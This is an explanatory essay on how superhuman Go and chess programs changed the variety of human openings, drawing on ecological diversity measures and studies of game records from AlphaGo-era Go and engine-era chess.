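# Does AI Widen or Narrow the Range of Strategies People Use?

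## What does it mean for strategies to widen or narrow, and how is it measured?

Strategic diversity is how many different strategies the people in a population use and how evenly they use them. Artificial intelligence can affect it because machines now outperform people at games such as Go and chess and at some kinds of design and trading work, and people copy what works. Copying machines might widen the range of strategies by introducing options nobody had considered, or narrow it because everyone can copy the same machine. Researchers have studied this in game records, drug design, financial markets, writing and science. They took most of their measures from ecologists, who used them to compare the species in different forests, and from economists who study monopoly.

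Go has unusually good records. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and professionals soon began to train with similar programs. Studies differ on how this changed their play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found a sudden rise in creativity. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analyzed nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and found players increasingly relying on a few corner patterns. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) mention both results, along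 with evidence that openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then settled down. These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things.

### Novelty, diversity and turnover

Here, a strategy is any way of doing a task that an observer can recognize and count, such as an opening in Go, a rule for trading shares, or a type of molecule to try as a drug. An optimizer is a system that searches for the option scoring highest on a stated objective, such as the probability of winning. It is superhuman when it beats the best people at that task, regardless of its other abilities. In Go the margin is large, as measured by Elo ratings, which convert into one player's chance of beating another. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned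 without human games, reached 5,185. On the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the disagreement over AI and creativity comes from treating novelty and diversity as the same thing. Novelty is a property of a single item, judged against a reference set. A Go opening is novel if it appears in no earlier record. Diversity is a property of the set itself and depends on how the whole population divides its choices. One player can produce a novel opening, but it takes many players to change the diversity of openings, so novelty can rise while diversity falls. For example, the corner pattern that became the most popular of the AI years was novel when it appeared, but it soon made openings more alike as many players adopted it. Choi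 and colleagues found that professionals had almost never played it before 2017, and that its share then jumped to 18.7%.

Turnover is how much the mix of strategies changes from one period to the next. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity* (Gotelli and Chao, 2013) describes two woodlands that each have ten equally common tree species but share none. The two are equally diverse, but if they were the same woodland a century apart, turnover would be total. Concentration is the share of use that the few most popular strategies take. It usually falls as diversity rises, though the arithmetic below shows that the two don't always move together.

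### Counting strategies

Suppose players use ten openings, each in 10% of games. A few years after a strong program comes out, one opening accounts for 60% of games, and fourteen others account for about 2.9% each.

The crudest measure is richness, the number of different strategies on record, usually written *S*. It rises from 10 to 15, so on this count play has widened. But richness gives an opening that somebody tries once a year the same weight as the one in most games. Ecologists get round this with a family of measures called Hill numbers. If $p_i$ is the share of strategy *i*, the diversity of order *q* is

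$$
{}^{q}D = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}
$$

The order *q* sets how heavily common strategies count. At *q* = 0, every term in the sum equals one, so the formula gives richness. Values below 1 favor rare strategies, and values above 1 favor common ones. For any *q*, *S* equally common strategies give a result of *S*. This makes the result easy to read as an effective number, which is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same score as the real, uneven mix.

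At *q* = 1 the exponent breaks down, since it divides by zero, but the formula approaches a limit:

$$
{}^{1}D = \exp(H), \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i
$$

*H* is Shannon entropy, which you can think of as the average surprise of a move. Rare moves are more surprising than common ones, and each move's surprise is weighted by how often it occurs. Lichess' *Entropy in the Opening* contrasts a high-entropy chess position, with three almost equally popular replies, with one where masters had chosen the same move in 430 of 462 games. In the Go example, *H* is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 3.56, or about 1.73, and exp(*H*), the Shannon diversity, is about 5.6, down from 10 before the program came out.

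Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that the last step, taking the exponential of the entropy, is necessary to measure diversity. A community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but its entropy is only a third higher (4 versus 3, using base-two logarithms). In the openings example, entropy falls by a quarter while the effective number of openings falls by 44%, so reporting entropy as diversity would make the loss look much smaller than it is.

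Real openings are even more lopsided. In the 118,348 games between humans that Beheim analyzed, from 1600 to 2024, players used 256 of the 16,902 possible ways to play the first two moves. Eight of those cover 90% of the games, and the Shannon diversity of the whole collection is only 11.1.

At *q* = 2 the Hill number becomes the inverse Simpson index:

$$
{}^{2}D = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^2}
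$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two games drawn at random (with replacement) have the same opening. That chance rises from one in ten to more than one in three, so the effective number falls from 10 to about 2.7.

Economists know the same sum as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, and use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It comes on two scales. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* squares percentages, so in its example four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market score 2,600 out of a possible 10,000. ProMarket (2024) explains that one can also square shares between zero and one, in which case a complete monopoly scores one. Choi and colleagues used this second scale for corner patterns and found a rise from about 0.005 to 0.05. The change is easier to see in the inverse, the effective number of patterns, which fell from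 about 200 to about 20.

The four-item concentration ratio, CR4, is a simpler measure that adds up the shares of the four most popular strategies. It ignores everything below fourth place and how the top four divide their total, so four openings with 17% each would score the same as the example, where one opening dominates. For Go corners, CR4 rose from between 8 and 13% to 37%.

| Measure | Before | After |
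|---|---|---|
| Richness | 10 | 15 |
| Shannon diversity, exp(*H*) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 10 | 2.7 |
| HHI (shares from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| CR4 | 40% | 69% |

None of these figures depends on which openings are in the mix. For turnover one needs a measure that compares the two lists item by item, and the usual choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P* be the old distribution of shares, *Q* the new one and *M* the average of the two. Then

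$$
\mathrm{JSD}(P \Vert Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert M), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert M) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i}
$$

With base-two logarithms, as used here, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If all ten old openings survive among the fifteen and one of them has become the favorite, the divergence is about 0.35. If players have replaced all ten with fifteen new ones, it is 1, although the table would be the same in both cases.

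### One person and the whole population

The measures so far pool all the games, so they can't distinguish ten specialists who each play a different opening from ten generalists who each play all ten equally often. Ecologists meet the same problem when they compare one site with a whole region. For Shannon diversity, Jost shows that the diversity within the average site (alpha) times the diversity between sites (beta) equals the diversity of the pool (gamma). If each player counts as a site, gamma is 10 for both groups, but the specialists have an alpha of 1 and a beta of 10, while the generalists have an alpha of 10 and a beta of 1.

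Suppose ten players each specialize in a different opening. If they all start consulting the same program and play the same five openings equally often, each player's range grows from one opening to five, but the group's range shrinks from ten to five. A player who looked only at her own games would correctly conclude that the program had broadened her play.

Youngblood and colleagues report a similar pattern outside games. In their experiment, each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a tool that did not use AI, but the group's ideas became more alike. Measuring only individual diversity would miss that convergence. It could also mislead in the other direction. According to *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022), players try more openings early in their careers and specialize later, so a sample of aging players could show shrinking individual repertoires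 even if the population kept all its variety.

### Grain, sample size and starting year

A researcher first has to decide what counts as one strategy. Beheim used the first two moves of the game. Choi and colleagues used the first eight alternating moves within a corner, and Shin and colleagues followed the entire sequence of play up to move 60 to find the first move that made it historically new. This choice can change the direction of a result as well as its size. If each of the ten openings in the earlier example had two equally common continuations, there would be twenty lines of play at 5% each. If the dominant opening afterwards had twelve equally common continuations, because players were now exploring it, and the other fourteen openings had one each, Shannon diversity would still fall from 10 to 5.6 at the level of openings but rise from 20 to 25 at the level of continuations.

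In Beheim's records, for example, the diversity of the first two moves fell to its lowest levels from 1992 to 2015, while one family of openings, in which both players begin on the 4-4 points of neighboring corners, branched out far more than in earlier decades. Beheim's 11.1 effective openings can't be meaningfully compared with the 20 effective corner patterns derived from the HHI of Choi and colleagues, because the two figures differ in level of detail, period and order *q*.

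These formulas also treat any two strategies as equally different. Gotelli and Chao point out that a wood of closely related oaks gets the same score as a wood of oaks, maples and pines if both have the same number of species in the same proportions. Similarly, two Go sequences that differ by one unimportant stone count as two strategies. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Hill numbers to account for similarity between items, which is important for chemists with thousands of near-identical molecules.

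The number of strategies observed also depends on sample size, because small samples miss rare strategies. Roswell (2021), in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, warns that two ecologists could survey the same places with the same techniques and find opposite trends in richness because one of them sampled more. The Go example shows the same problem. With 20 games from each period, the expected number of different openings falls from about 8.8 to 7.2, an apparent decline. With 200 games from each, it rises from almost exactly 10 to 15. Sample size affects higher-order Hill numbers less, because they give more weight to common strategies, which even a small sample includes. Drawing samples of equal size also helps. Beheim repeatedly drew 100 games from each period and averaged the results, because more than half of the games in the data date from after 2007.

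Measures of novelty have a similar problem. As the record grows, a given sequence is more likely to have been played before, so measured novelty tends to fall even if players stay just as inventive. The rise that Shin and colleagues found after AlphaGo is more impressive because it happened despite this tendency.

The choice of starting year can affect the result as much as the choice of formula. Choi and colleagues start in 2003 and find more than a decade of stability before the break. In Beheim's longer record, the diversity of the first two moves peaked in the early 1980s, fell to lows in 1996 and 2012, and rose moderately once superhuman programs arrived. Openings in the AI years were therefore more diverse than in 2012 but less diverse than in the early 1980s, and the 2012 low came four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

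## What happened to Go openings after AlphaGo?

A game of Go starts on an empty board. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. Both sides usually begin in the corners, where the edges of the board help enclose territory. Over the centuries, players worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki in Japanese, in which both sides make good moves and neither gains an advantage. For example, one player might take the corner while the other builds a wall of stones facing the center. Players relied on experience and opinion to judge whether such a trade was fair until programs could estimate its value numerically.

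Professionals now routinely play the early 3-3 invasion, as Go programs do. Many games begin with a stone on a 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can then play at the 3-3 point and take the corner, but this gives the first player a wall. Players long considered this a bad trade early in the game, when most of the board is still open and a wall can influence a lot of it. In *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (Sun, 2017), the professional Xu Ying said that teachers never allowed anyone to play there so early.

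DeepMind never released AlphaGo to the public, so professionals train with programs built on the same ideas. In South Korea they mostly use KataGo, which is free. It shows the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move and marks its first choice with a blue spot, without giving reasons. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Michelle Kim (2026) describes how Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, follows the blue spot every morning and tries to work out why the program prefers that move. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), he studies for more than ten hours a day.

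### Better moves and earlier departures from the record

Shin and colleagues used KataGo to grade professionals' opening play. For each of the first 60 moves of a game, they had the program simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after KataGo's move. If KataGo's move led to a 54% chance of winning and the player's to 51%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. They then estimated how the same players' scores changed over time, so that an influx of stronger professionals would not look like an improvement in how people play.

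The scores hardly changed from 1950 to 2016. They climbed after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and similar programs became available. The average gain for an ordinary move was about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimates, a player at the new standard would gain about 18 points by move 60 against an opponent at the old one. However, those estimates assume that a program will play out the rest of the game, and a lead of that size is much easier to lose when two people are playing. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player and blogger, interprets the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* as evidence that programs have had little effect on how well people perform.

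It also matters that a program grades the moves. In Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go since AIs have become best*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that people who train against machines will naturally make more of the moves that machines rate highly. KataGo is far stronger than any professional on even terms, so its grades must largely reflect real strength, but they may also reward players for playing in a similar style.

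To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues took the number of each game's first unprecedented move and subtracted it from 60, so a game whose first new move was move 10 scored 50. These scores jumped as well, and the new moves got better. Before the programs, a game's first new move was about 0.6 points worse than an ordinary move, but afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse.

Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty made people play better. Each game has only one new move, about one in sixty of those KataGo graded, so better new moves account directly for only about 3% of the overall gain. Trying new moves may still have helped by leading to positions that players then handled well, or the same hours of study may have increased both novelty and quality.

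A simpler possibility is that professionals had memorized the program's moves. To test this, the team set aside every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the other 60% had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game on record. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred moves, even though a memorized sequence would have run out there. The team then added to the record 600,000 moves from games a program had played against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that sequences copied from those games would not count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

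These tests are better at ruling out that players recited AI moves from memory than that they imitated AI more loosely. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice can still be its second, or another program's first. The 600,000 moves make up only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, a small part of what professionals could have seen on their own screens.

### Corner patterns became more alike

A game can differ early on from every recorded game and still consist largely of familiar parts, such as the eight-stone corner patterns that Choi and colleagues counted. They looked only at the corner where fighting starts, because earlier stones affect what happens in the other three. As a check, they also counted ten-stone patterns. Their AI period starts in February 2017 with the release of Leela, the first program of this strength that professionals could use.

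Much of the drop from about 200 effective patterns to about 20 comes from the single pattern that reached 18.7% of use. The HHI squares each share, so this pattern alone contributes about 0.035 of a total of about 0.05. But use of the other patterns also became much more concentrated. If the pattern's share and the HHI peaked in the same year, removing that pattern would leave only about 40 effective patterns, a fifth of the old number.

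The new patterns were better by the programs' standards. The five most popular patterns of the earlier years quickly fell out of use, and four of the five most popular patterns of the AI years had been rare before. When Choi and colleagues checked the chance of winning move by move, the new patterns kept the two sides closer to even, as a joseki is meant to do. So some of the lost variety was probably patterns that favored one side without anyone being able to tell.

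The best players converged the most. In 2021, the ten most common opening patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same ten patterns had made up about 4% and 2.5%. This is unusual, since studies of AI at work often find that it helps weaker workers more. Choi and colleagues suggest that a program that gives no reasons is most useful to people who can work out the reasons themselves. Similarly, in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, South Korea's head coach, Mok Jin-seok, says he thinks Shin absorbs the programs' moves better than other professionals do. Top players may also have more reason to prepare, because a small mistake in the opening does more damage against a strong opponent.

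Players also spent less time thinking about corner patterns and more time on the later stages of the game, which they can't prepare at home. Variety may have shifted to those stages too. Counting move sequences wouldn't reveal this shift, because nearly every middle-game position was already unique before AlphaGo. Researchers would need to measure style instead, such as how often a player attacks or how much territory they give up for influence.

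### The first two moves since 1600

Beheim covers a much longer period in less detail. The main diversity figures cover only the first two moves, but the records allow a comparison of 31,559 games from 2016 to 2024 with four centuries of earlier play. Handicap games are not included.

The earliest games in the collection come from China, where the rules fixed the position of the first four stones. Japan had dropped that rule, but Japanese players still kept mostly to 3-4 points for hundreds of years. In the early 1930s, young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen experimented with radically different openings. At one point between 1868 and 1945, diversity reached 25.7 effective openings, more than twice the figure for the whole collection. Most of the experiments died out after the Second World War. Around the same time, compensation points for White, who moves second, became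 standard, so White didn't have to play as aggressively to catch up and Black had to play less cautiously.

Opening diversity recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s. Around 1985, the opening with stones on the 4-4 points of neighboring corners quickly became popular and displaced many rarer ones. This looks a lot like what happened to corner patterns after 2017, but it came three decades before AlphaGo.

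Against this background, AlphaGo's effect looks modest. Year-to-year turnover spiked in 2018, then fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level. Moves three to five followed the same pattern. Diversity rose moderately, and a few rare openings came back, including one in which White starts on a 3-3 point.

Beheim compared the first 50 moves of sampled games by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one game into another. On a map that places similar games close together, new clusters appeared in 1868–1945 and again in the decades after World War II, but none appeared after AlphaGo.

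The reason may be that the programs' openings largely resembled the ones people already favored. This was true even of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and could have settled on openings that no professional would recognize. Beheim argues that AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary to players in 2016 but would have been to players in 1916.

The long decline in diversity before AlphaGo must have another explanation. Professionals usually review a game together after finishing it, so records of who played whom roughly show how ideas spread. Beheim used an algorithm to find clusters in this network of players. After the war, diversity was highest when players formed many small communities, and it fell as those communities merged into a few large ones. Having more players did not increase diversity. The peak in the early 1980s came when there were about half as many players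 as today, and diversity was the lowest on record in the periods with the most players.

This is a correlation, and many other things changed over the same decades. But it makes sense that a move would disappear faster when everyone hears the same verdict on it. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the most admired players of the century, criticized an eighth move that was growing more popular and had a respectable winning record. Professionals soon stopped playing it, though no program was involved.

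### One game at three levels of detail

The three studies differ in what they count, what they measure and when they start.

| | Shin and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Beheim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–2021 | 2003–2021 | 1600–2024 |
| Unit | Whole sequence, up to move 60 | First eight stones in one corner | Mainly the first two moves |
| Measure | How early a game becomes new | Concentration | Diversity and turnover |
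| After AlphaGo | Earlier | Sharply up | Diversity up moderately; turnover up briefly |

A game in which both players start on 4-4 points and Black invades at 3-3 on the fifth move is entirely traditional in Beheim's count, because the invasion comes after the second move. In the corner count, it adds to the concentration, because the players will probably continue with the same eight stones as many other players. In the novelty count, it may well be original, because that count includes the stones in the other corners, and their arrangement may never have occurred together with this invasion. More than half of all games diverge from every earlier game in the record before move 10.

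Players can therefore create new openings from a small number of patterns. Even if they used only 20 in each corner, the four corners would allow 160,000 combinations, more than the number of games in Beheim's collection.

Because the corner count starts in 2003, it can't show whether 200 effective patterns was normal for professional Go or unusually many. It also ends in 2021, so the concentration may have eased or grown since then. Beheim's finding that turnover settled down by 2024 can't show which happened, because a settled mix can be either varied or uniform.

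### No professionals without programs

None of these studies has a control group of professionals who carried on without strong programs, because the programs became available to the whole profession at about the same time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the long stability of corner patterns before 2017.

The evidence that AI caused the change is fairly convincing for corner patterns. The change was large and sudden, it came just as the first program became available, and the patterns that took over were ones that programs rate highly. It is hard to think of anything else in 2017 that would explain all of this. The evidence is weaker for the moderate rise in the diversity of the first two moves, because that rise started from the 2012 low and larger swings had happened in earlier decades without any program.

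Researchers can't separate the effect of having a superhuman teacher from the effect of everyone having similar ones. Comparing strong and weak professionals doesn't help, because both groups had the programs, and game records don't show who studied with which program or for how long. If half the profession had trained with a program that preferred different joseki, corners might have stayed more varied while play improved just as much.

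### What the players say

Professionals' accounts changed over the decade. In 2017 the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before (DeepMind, 2017). By 2021 Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2017, was complaining that the same opening moves kept coming up. Kim's article quotes him as finding it "very tiring and painful to watch." These accounts fit the data rather well, since Zhou spoke just before turnover peaked and Ke spoke after players had settled on a few corner patterns.

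Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat, told Kim that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. But Lee also took Go as proof that people improve quickly when they learn from AI. In September 2026, he described the difference between his ability and Shin Jin-seo's as that between heaven and earth, according to *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* in the South Korean newspaper Financial News (장민권, 2026).

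Kim's article also reports that over a third of top players' moves match the programs' recommendations. In a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League, Shin Jin-seo's moves matched 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%. But players can match a program without copying it, because the best move is often obvious to a professional. When Shin and colleagues compared moves from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo's first choice, about 40% matched, although for most of those years there was no such program to copy. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers only the first 60 moves of each game. Still, it shows that match rates need to be compared with a baseline from before AlphaGo to tell how much players are copying the programs.

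Many players told Kim that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what a program suggests. The 40% average can't show whether they are right, because it covers the decades before AI as well as the years since. Players may also be thinking of whole patterns rather than single moves, in which case the corner data support their claim.

The programs helped some players compete. Kim Chae-young, a top female professional, said that she had to abandon much of what she had learned, but also that analyzing leading men's games showed her that they made mistakes. Kim's article reports that women used to have little access to the male circles where the best training took place, and that programs have given them a much better way to study. It also reports that programs have narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. More people can therefore compete at a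 high level, even though their openings have become more similar.

Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Kim that even the top players haven't been able to deduce general principles from the programs' moves. This may be part of the reason openings converged, since a player who doesn't understand why a move works takes a risk whenever they depart from it.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *go lives*, describes as roughly equivalent to one extra move at the start. The third move of the first game took him completely by surprise, and he lost. According to 羊城晚报, he told reporters afterwards that all his preparation had been useless within two moves and that he never recovered his composure. He had to rely more on his own judgment in the next two games and won both, the last by 11.5 points, as 권준영 (2026)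 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*.

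## Did chess engines make chess more uniform?

The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, nineteen years before AlphaGo beat the Go player Lee Sedol. Chess players have therefore had much longer than Go players to learn from strong programs, which they call engines. According to TechSpot, Stockfish, a leading engine, is rated about 3,653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human player. By the usual Elo formula, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in a hundred games against it.

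An engine searches through possible continuations and scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, and 0 means the engine rates the position as balanced. The engine also displays the sequence of best moves for both sides that led to the score.

Organizers ban engines during games, so players use them beforehand. They pick an opening, look up the engine's best moves for each reply the opponent might make, and memorize them. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) describes players spending months on this before a world championship match, knowing that most of what they prepare will never come up. According to The Spectator's *Off the beaten track* (2025), anyone can use powerful engines through the cloud, and positions that once took days to analyze by hand now take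 an hour or two. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory.

### Why shared engines lead to draws

Suppose a player finds a line that gives White an advantage of 60 centipawns. It may win a game, but the moves are public the same day, and every rival can use an engine to look for Black's best defense. If there is one, the advantage disappears; otherwise, players with Black avoid the line. Either way, well-prepared opponents end up in balanced positions. TechSpot reports that Peter Doggers, who wrote *The Chess Revolution*, told Bloomberg that players had given up about five years earlier on getting clear advantages from the opening.

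Better play also seems to produce more draws without any shared preparation. In *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues (2022) tested AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself, under several sets of rules. It played thousands of games at one second per move and at one minute per move. Under every set of rules, the share of draws was higher at one minute. This fits the common belief that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

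It is harder to say how much draws have increased among people. *Chess grandmasters find new ways to win by making less optimal moves*, a March 2026 Bloomberg article by Lincoln, reports more draws at top tournaments. Tomašev and colleagues also write that decisive games have declined at elite events, but they give no figures. The best-known example is the 2018 world championship, in which Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve slow games. Even if each game had an 80% chance of a draw, twelve in a row would happen only about 7% of the time, so that match probably makes draws in top chess look more common than they are.

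The draw rate doesn't measure how varied the play is. Two players could draw twelve games with twelve different openings, or play the same opening every time and never draw.

The popularity of the drawish Berlin Defense did not start with engines. The Berlin is one of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, an old and common opening for White. Vladimir Kramnik used it four times against Kasparov in their 2000 championship match, drew all four games and took the title. Engines of the time scored its main position at about one pawn in White's favor, whereas modern engines rate most Berlin positions as equal. Other players took up the defense after Kramnik's success, and it became Black's main way to play for a draw against the Ruy Lopez.

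### How players copy moves

Chess did not become more uniform by the coarsest measure, White's first move. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) covers 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated at least 2,000, a group that includes many masters well below the elite. Each first move's share of games stayed mostly constant over the whole period, although engines overtook people in the middle of it.

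Players' choices changed more later in the opening. In the Najdorf Sicilian, a position reached after five moves by each side, some continuations stayed popular, one nearly disappeared, and a one-square advance of White's pawn on the edge of the board (h3) spread quickly. Such positions are common enough for players to study and still offer several moves of about equal strength.

To find out why shares change, the researchers started with a model in which players copy moves at random from last year's games. Each move's expected share then stays the same. They next gave each move *i* a fitness *f* that depends on its current share *p*, so that the expected share in the following year is

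$$
\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t+1}] = \frac{f_i(p_{i,t})\,p_{i,t}}{\sum_j f_j(p_{j,t})\,p_{j,t}}
$$

If a move's fitness falls as its share grows, players favor it when it is rare and avoid it when it is common. The full model also accounts for how often the move wins, how often it wins for the year's top 50 players, and how often those players choose it.

Players favored many moves when they were rare. For example, when White opens by moving the queen's pawn two squares, Black usually replies by moving the queen's pawn or a knight. Players chose each reply more often than random copying predicts when it was rare, and less often when it was common. The largest deviation for the queen's pawn reply was 1.9%, which is small for a single year but can add up over time. This tendency keeps alternatives in use, whereas Go players rushed toward a few corner patterns.

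Other moves spread or declined for different reasons. In the Caro-Kann Defense, players gradually abandoned a pawn capture that had been losing games, and engine analysis confirmed that another move was stronger. The Najdorf pawn push became more popular when top players won with it. Chess writers trace such pushes to engines, and elite players often have teams who study engine suggestions. Lappo and colleagues therefore suspect that ordinary masters picked up the idea from the elite.

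The model doesn't include engine use and treats 1980 to 2019 as a single period, so it can't show whether players copied one another differently before engines. Elite players may also behave differently from the thousands of masters in the database. In the world championship matches of 2016, 2018 and 2021, players answered the queen's pawn opening with the knight move in all but one game. In Go, too, the best players converged the most.

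### People started narrow and AlphaZero started wide

In 2021 Thomas McGrath, Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues at DeepMind and Google compared how human chess openings changed over the centuries with how AlphaZero's changed during training. They took the human games from the database of the chess company ChessBase. In the records from the 1500s, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares. Over the following centuries, players came to accept moving the queen's pawn, the queen's bishop's pawn or a knight as good alternatives.

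By contrast, AlphaZero's neural network began with random settings, so it tried all of White's 20 legal first moves. As it played against itself, it dropped most of them and settled on much the same main moves as people had.

Part of this contrast comes from the starting points. AlphaZero began by playing at random, which gave it the widest possible range, so its play could hardly do anything except narrow. The human record begins with a small number of surviving games, which would miss rare openings even if people played them. AlphaZero also had nobody to copy, whereas human players could copy fashionable moves from one another from the beginning.

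AlphaZero's training also had more than one possible outcome. The researchers trained it four times and looked at the probabilities each network assigned to Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez before calculating ahead. Two networks gave the Berlin Defense about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and put between 85% and 90% on an equally good pawn move. On the inverse Simpson index, each network has an effective number of 1.2 to 1.3 replies, while the four pooled have about 2.2. If players all copied one of these networks, their replies would therefore vary less than if they copied all four, with no obvious gain in strength.

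### Worse moves on purpose

If everyone has studied the best moves, a player can gain by choosing something else. Suppose the usual move gives an expected score of 50%, while a slightly worse one gives 45% if the opponent finds the right reply and 65% if not. The second move is the better choice if the opponent misses the right reply more than a quarter of the time. But once the game is public, rivals look up that reply, and the player soon needs a new surprise.

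At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Ruy Lopez with a move that engines rate below the standard replies. According to TechSpot, the commentator Peter Leko, a former championship challenger, said he hadn't seen it in 25 years. The move forced Praggnanandhaa's opponent to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. At the same event, Hikaru Nakamura tried a theoretically weaker and much less studied branch of a common opening, but drew.

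Not all surprise moves are inferior. Doggers describes some that look strange but that the computer scores as equal. The Spectator gives two examples from Caruana's victory at the 2025 US Championship. In one game, he recaptured with a pawn instead of the queen, a choice seen in about 1% of games. In a later game, he made a quiet pawn move on his third turn that top players almost never make. He won both games.

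An engine's score doesn't reveal how difficult a position is for a person. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) tried to measure this difficulty using 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. If the best move is Δ centipawns better than the second best, the assumed chance that a player finds it is

$$
p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}
$$

where Δ₀ is 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the gap is 10 centipawns, an expert finds the best move 73% of the time and a beginner 52%. Adding up −log₂ *p* over the next eight half-moves gives a difficulty between 0 and 8 bits. For experts, sequences above 4 bits were most common when the engine's score was close to zero.

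Barthelemy concludes that experts find balanced positions especially challenging. But the measure is highest when the two best moves are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one the player picks. The result is better evidence that balanced positions offer many reasonable moves. If so, players whose preparation leads to balanced positions may still choose different moves.

### Do engines find the surprises too?

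One objection is that these unusual moves are just another product of engine preparation. In a Hacker News discussion of the Bloomberg article, *AI Perfected Chess. Humans Made It Unpredictable Again* (GMoromisato, 2026), the commenter NitpickLawyer argues that grandmasters analyze their surprises heavily with engines, looking for moves that are bad only if the opponent finds a reply whose point may lie 10 to 15 moves ahead.

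This comment is anonymous, but it plausibly describes how professionals prepare, since nobody would want to risk a bad move without checking it. Checking a move is different from thinking of it, though. The Spectator notes that anyone can find an unplayed opening move, but most such moves pose no new problems. Picking the few that lead to rich positions takes expertise, and if computers could flag them, somebody would already have played them.

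A rare opening adds to the variety of play whether or not an engine suggested it. The skeptic's point about engine help would matter more if everyone's engine recommended the same surprises, but opponents would then come to expect them.

A recent example is the tenth game of the 2026 world championship, in which the defending champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, made a queen move on move 8 that no master had played in that position. His opponent, Javokhir Sindarov, thought for some time, then made an unexpected rook move on move 9. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) describes the rook move as a way to avoid the opponent's preparation, and Gukesh needed more than twenty minutes to answer it. The time Sindarov spent suggests that he worked out the idea at the board, without an engine, though he may have studied it at home.

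Defector called the match's openings "varied and interesting" after seven games, and the first ten games support this. They included eight named openings. Only the Berlin and Petrov's Defense appeared twice, and both times the players departed from the earlier game's moves within the first five moves. The inverse Simpson index is about 7.1 for named openings but 1.9 for White's first move, because seven of the ten games began with the king's pawn.

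Ten games between two people are weak evidence about chess as a whole. Players in a match have a particular reason to vary their openings, because the opponent can study yesterday's opening overnight. Gukesh was also two points behind after game 6 and had to take risks. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026) reported that he chose the Modern Defense in the ninth game to create winning chances with Black. But the players had already used three openings in the first four games, all of which were draws. Eight of the ten games ended in draws, so a match can have both varied openings and frequent draws.

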